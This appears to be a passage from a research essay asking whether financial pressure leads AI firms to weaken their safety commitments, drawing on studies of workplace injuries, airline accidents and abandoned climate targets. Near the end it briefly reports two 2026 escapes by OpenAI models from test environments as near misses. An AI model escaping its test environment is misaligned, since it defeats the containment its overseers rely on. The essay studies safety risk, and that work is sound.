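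Board minutes would show what Anthropic's directors knew when they approved version 3.0. Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report, so there is probably a dated formal record. The papers sent to directors would be more useful than the minutes, which are often brief and written with lawsuits in mind. If those papers included an estimate of the revenue a pause would cost, that would show that money was part of the decision, though not that it was decisive.

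Finding an explicit document and failing to find one are not equally informative. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% belief that pressure caused a certain weakening. If it did, the chance that an email saying so comes to light is 20%. If it didn't, the chance of finding an email that misleadingly suggests it is 1%. Finding one raises the probability to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 90%.

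Finding nothing lowers it only to 26%, because most such conversations leave no record that outsiders will ever see.

Courts can force a firm to hand over documents it would never publish. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made private emails among the founders public. A case under California's act about a firm violating its own framework might reveal drafts of that framework. But the parties ask for documents that help them win, judges can seal commercial secrets, and a settlement may end the case before anyone testifies. Firms that get sued are also not a random sample, so court records are more useful for explaining particular revisions than for measuring how often pressure matters.

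Staff can describe discussions that nobody wrote down. In some cases researchers would know whom to interview. Google DeepMind, for example, named the five people who developed version 2.0 of its framework. Current employees may own shares and fear for their jobs, while former employees may have left in anger. Both may also remember the reasons for a decision differently once it has become controversial. Interviewing people separately about dates and the order of events would be more reliable than asking them about motives. Someone who can't say whether money influenced a colleague may still remember whether the promise to pause was cut from the draft before the funding talks began.

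## What studies of other industries found about financial pressure and safety

Economists who study factories and airlines can count thousands of injuries or accidents, and some have found financial shocks that began outside the firms. Their results give a rough idea of how much financial pressure might affect safety. But nearly all of these studies measure harm, so they can't show whether firms under pressure rewrite their safety commitments.

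### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at US workplaces with the parent company's profit relative to analysts' forecasts. The injury data came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the sample covered 35,350 establishment-years (one workplace in one year) from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011.

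*Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a study of workplace injuries and earnings forecasts. About one employee in 24 was injured at firms that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it by more. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the firms, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at those that met or just beat the forecast.

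Firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that met them. A manager whose firm is a cent short can close the gap by speeding up a production line or postponing some training. A manager who is 30 cents short can't, and one who is 30 cents ahead doesn't need to. The extra injuries therefore appear at firms whose managers took such steps to reach the forecast and succeeded.

A researcher who only compared firms that missed the forecast with firms that didn't would overlook this. In an invented example, 3.7 of every 100 employees are injured at firms that miss the forecast and at firms that beat it comfortably, and 4.2 at firms that just meet it. If a third of the firms that don't miss the forecast just meet it, the average for all firms that don't miss is about 3.9. The researcher would conclude that firms that miss forecasts are slightly safer, and that financial pressure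 does no harm.

The same applies to AI firms with listed parents. Alphabet beat its forecast by two cents a share in February 2025, so that quarter would count as one under pressure by Caskey and Ozel's rule, but not in a study that treats only misses as pressure. The pressure should also come before the results, while managers can still affect them, so the policy changes Google made on the day of the results came too late to raise that quarter's profit.

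In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel give two likely reasons for higher injuries at firms straining to meet earnings forecasts. Employees may have worked faster or longer, and the firms may have cut spending on training and supervision. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the evidence for cuts comes from a broader category of discretionary spending. Among firms that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where that spending had fallen and where output per employee had risen.

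The main weakness is that nothing outside the firms determined which of them ended up just above a forecast. Managers who push for every cent of earnings may neglect safety in every period. Other results make it less likely that this explains the whole finding. Among firms that just met forecasts, injury rates were about 6% lower where unions were strong and about 5% lower in states with high premiums for workers' injury insurance. They were also lower at firms with a lot of government business, which can be refused contracts if their safety records are poor. Managers seem to have taken fewer risks where injuries cost the firm more.

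### Investors can push either way

Firms strain to meet analysts' forecasts, but analysts' attention also seems to protect workers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts. Those firms also invested more in safety, discussed it more often on earnings calls and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. The link between analyst coverage and safety was stronger where unions were weak, so analysts may partly replace supervision by unions.

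Analysts choose which firms to follow, and they may prefer well-run ones. Bradley and colleagues used methods meant to reduce this problem, but it is harder to rule out here than in a study of a shock that nobody chose. Even if analysts do protect workers, they may not protect people outside the firm, since harm to those people may cost the company little.

Other investors have had the opposite effect. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) looks at companies that break a condition of a loan, which gives the lender more say over how they are run. It attributes worse safety at these companies to the lenders' pressure to cut costs.

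UCLA Anderson Review reports that companies became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. These companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, so the finding fits Roberto Tallarita's worry about Anthropic's listing. But the new owners also hoped to resell the companies, and a clean safety record makes a company easier to sell. A firm preparing to list has the same reason to look careful, so the finding doesn't show what a listing would do.

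### Windfalls, maturing debt and oil prices

A badly run firm may both lose money and neglect its machines, which would link poor finances to injuries even if neither caused the other. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, addressed this by using three events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to how those firms ran their factories. The study covered 43,721 establishment-years from 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009.

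For each shock, they paired workplaces whose parent company was exposed to it with similar workplaces whose parent wasn't, then compared the changes in injury rates. The estimates in the table are for a one-standard-deviation change in annual cash flow, or about 15% of a firm's assets.

| Event | Exposed workplaces | Estimated effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| In 2004 a US law let firms bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | Those whose parent had foreign profits | 8.7% fewer after a gain in cash |
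| In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped renewing many loans | Those whose parent had a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more after a loss of cash |
| Oil prices rose and fell sharply between 2002 and 2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer after a gain in cash |

The tax law is the cleanest test of the three. Congress did not time it in response to conditions at any one factory, and injury rates at the two groups of workplaces had followed nearly identical trends before the law. Poor management could explain why a firm was short of money in 2003, but not why injuries then fell more at firms with profits abroad.

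The percentages in the table are larger than the changes that Cohn and Wardlaw observed. The foreign profits averaged about 4% of assets, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, and injuries at the exposed workplaces fell by about 2.4% relative to the others. They divided that by the size of the windfall to get 8.7%. (The coefficient they print for the credit crisis implies about 9%, not 11.9%.)

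The other two events are weaker evidence. Injury rates at exposed and unexposed workplaces were already moving differently before the credit crisis, although the result mostly held when the researchers matched the two groups on one characteristic at a time. The oil test included only 150 exposed workplaces, from 19 firms. Cohn and Wardlaw's best argument is that the three events affected largely different firms, so a hidden factor would have to produce the same misleading pattern three times.

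Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at ordinary differences in firms' finances. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (22 percentage points of its assets), injuries were 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries were not linked to the debt a firm took on afterwards, so the cost of injuries is unlikely to have caused the borrowing. Workplaces of firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. This is a reason for caution about any study that measures financial pressure by months of cash left, though few of these listed companies are likely to have been as close to running out as an AI start-up between funding rounds.

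Findings can also depend on which outcome a study measures. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an older study by Filer and Golbe, which found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. That study had a small sample and did not compare each firm with itself over time. Cohn and Wardlaw also suggest that a firm short of money may cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. An AI firm could likewise follow the wording of its safety framework while running cheaper tests.

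In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) applied a similar design to pollution, which mainly harms people outside the firm. They used US records of toxic releases from 1990 to 2014 and measured financial constraints from the wording of companies' disclosures. Toxic releases fell after each of three events that gave some firms more money. Tight finances had a greater effect where regulators enforced the rules less strictly and outsiders paid less attention.

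One of the three events was the same 2004 tax law, so the two studies are not fully independent. If the law affected firms with foreign profits in some other way that year, both results could be biased. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, found lower toxic emissions after a change in US monetary policy made it easier for some firms to get money. Plants whose parent companies benefited more from the change were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution.

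### Profits and accidents at airlines

Airlines resemble AI firms more than factories do, because there are few of them and their worst accidents are rare and severe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled an airline's expected number of accidents as its departures multiplied by an accident rate. She let that rate depend on the airline's operating margin in the previous year, the length of its flights and similar conditions. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident is expensive and can itself lower profit in the year it happens.

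A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, or one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate was just short of significance at the usual 5% level, but the association was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This is evidence against the idea that some airlines simply have managers who are good at both profit and safety. However, Rose did not have an outside shock to profits to study, so some other change at an airline could have affected both its margin and its accident rate.

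The link was strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. The accident data alone were too limited to confirm this difference. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money or may face closer inspection. The pattern resembles the prediction that a cash shortage should matter less at Google DeepMind than at a start-up.

A later study by Peter Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, and found that accident risk was highest at airlines performing very close to their profit goals. According to BYU, his university, an accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its goal. Madsen thinks earlier researchers got inconsistent results because they looked for a linear relationship between profits and accidents.

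Madsen's pattern matches Caskey and Ozel's, but it conflicts with Rose's for airlines that are doing badly. Rose would expect more accidents after a very unprofitable year, while Madsen would expect fewer. The studies cover different periods and measure performance differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Anyone studying AI firms therefore has two reasonable predictions to choose between in advance.

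Rose also shows how hard it is to study rare harm. The airlines she studied each averaged 1.35 accidents a year, but only 0.165 fatal ones, or about one every six years. She therefore combined fatal and nonfatal accidents, assuming that similar failures cause both. She also analysed incidents, such as near collisions, which were almost 30 times as common as accidents.

Incident counts depend on who reports them. A careful airline may report more of its near misses than a careless one. Reported near collisions rose in the 1980s after air traffic control began using software that logged them automatically. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, which might reflect better reporting. AI firms' records have the same problem. OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring in 2026, so it may now detect many incidents that it would have missed a year earlier.

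### Climate targets that disappeared

The closest parallel to a weakened safety commitment is a climate target that a company stops mentioning. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which collects environmental data from firms.

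| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it without having met it | 320 | 31% |

Some of the 320 companies may have replaced the target with a more ambitious one. But among those whose results the researchers could work out from emissions data, 63% would have missed the original target. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of the 320 targets disappeared in 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. Finnair's 2020 financial statements left out its target for that year and included new targets for 2025 and 2045. Under Zhu's rules for AI frameworks, that would count as one removed commitment and two additions.

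The media covered 3 of the 88 admitted misses and none of the 320 disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant abnormal stock returns over the three days around the release of the CDP data, the companies' own sustainability reports or news coverage. Yet companies had gained better environmental ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced the targets.

Investors may have reacted differently to the few misses that reached the headlines. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected from one day before the articles to ten days after. Two companies are too few to rule out other news as the cause. Both had admitted the miss in their own reports, so if investors do punish companies that admit a miss, companies are safer staying silent.

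In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34% of the companies' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more scrutiny may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. California's act gives AI firms a similar incentive to revise a promise before they break it. However, the comparison does not rely on an outside shock, so other differences between the countries could explain the gap, and companies elsewhere may have overstated their successes.

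The study uses the companies' own data, and companies that set targets for 2020 were larger and had better environmental records than others. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues set out to measure accountability, so their results do not show whether companies in financial trouble dropped more targets. The results also do not show that firms abandon most climate promises. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that, despite political opposition and a weaker economy, the number of net zero targets had grown and rollbacks were still the exception.

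### How the conditions differ for AI firms

| Study | Firms | What the researchers counted | Where the records come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caskey and Ozel | 868 | Injuries, about 4 per 100 employees | Reports that employers had to file |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | 2,251 | Injuries, about 4 per 100 employees | Logs that employers had to keep |
| Rose | 35 | Accidents, 1.35 per airline each year | Official accident records |
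| Madsen, as described by BYU | 133 | 915 accidents | Official accident records and compulsory accounts |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,041 | One outcome per company | The companies' own answers to a survey |
| Possible study of AI frameworks | 12 | 19 revisions by seven firms | Published texts, partly required by law since 2026 |

The effects in these studies are mostly between 5% and 15%, which is far too small to detect among AI firms. If pressured and calm periods were equally long, a study would need about 2,400 revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 12% higher under pressure. The effect at AI firms could be larger, because a start-up may depend on one product and one funding round, but the data on factories and airlines don't show that it is.

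AI firms also differ from industrial plants in who makes safety decisions. A plant manager can postpone maintenance without telling anyone, and hundreds of managers make such choices every week. Most AI firms rewrite their frameworks a few times a year, usually with senior executives' approval, and journalists read the result. The kind of financial pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied would probably first lead AI firms to shorten tests or reduce monitoring while leaving their published commitments unchanged.

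Some protections in other industries have no clear equivalent in AI. Few AI researchers belong to a union that can refuse unsafe work, and no insurer raises a firm's premium after each failed safety test. A large customer makes a firm safer only if the customer wants the same kind of safety. Government contracts were associated with fewer injuries in Caskey and Ozel's data, but they can also have the opposite effect, as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic showed.

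What we can learn from injury rates depends most on how severe the possible harm is. Employers bear much of the cost of an ordinary injury themselves, through higher wages and lost production. Cohn and Wardlaw very roughly estimate this cost at $99,000 per injury. A catastrophe could cost more than the firm is worth, but the firm's owners would lose only what they had invested. Rose mentions this limit as one reason firms near bankruptcy might neglect safety.

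Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can save $1 billion by skipping a safeguard, but doing so creates a 5% chance of $100 billion in damage. If the firm is worth $200 billion and has to pay for the damage, its owners' expected loss is $5 billion, which is more than they save. If the firm is worth only $10 billion, the owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is about $0.5 billion and they gain by taking the risk. A fall in the firm's value can therefore change its decision, but in 19 cases out of 20 no accident would follow and the accident record would look the same.

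That reasoning applies more to a failing start-up than to OpenAI, for which Sam Altman has sought a valuation of $1 trillion. A firm can be short of cash and still have a great deal to lose. Near misses, such as the two escapes by OpenAI's models in 2026, are more frequent than catastrophes and could be used as incidents were in Rose's study. But they would be useful only for studying dangers with similar causes. An escape from a test environment may reveal something about the risk of losing control of a model, but very little about whether a customer could use one to make a biological weapon.
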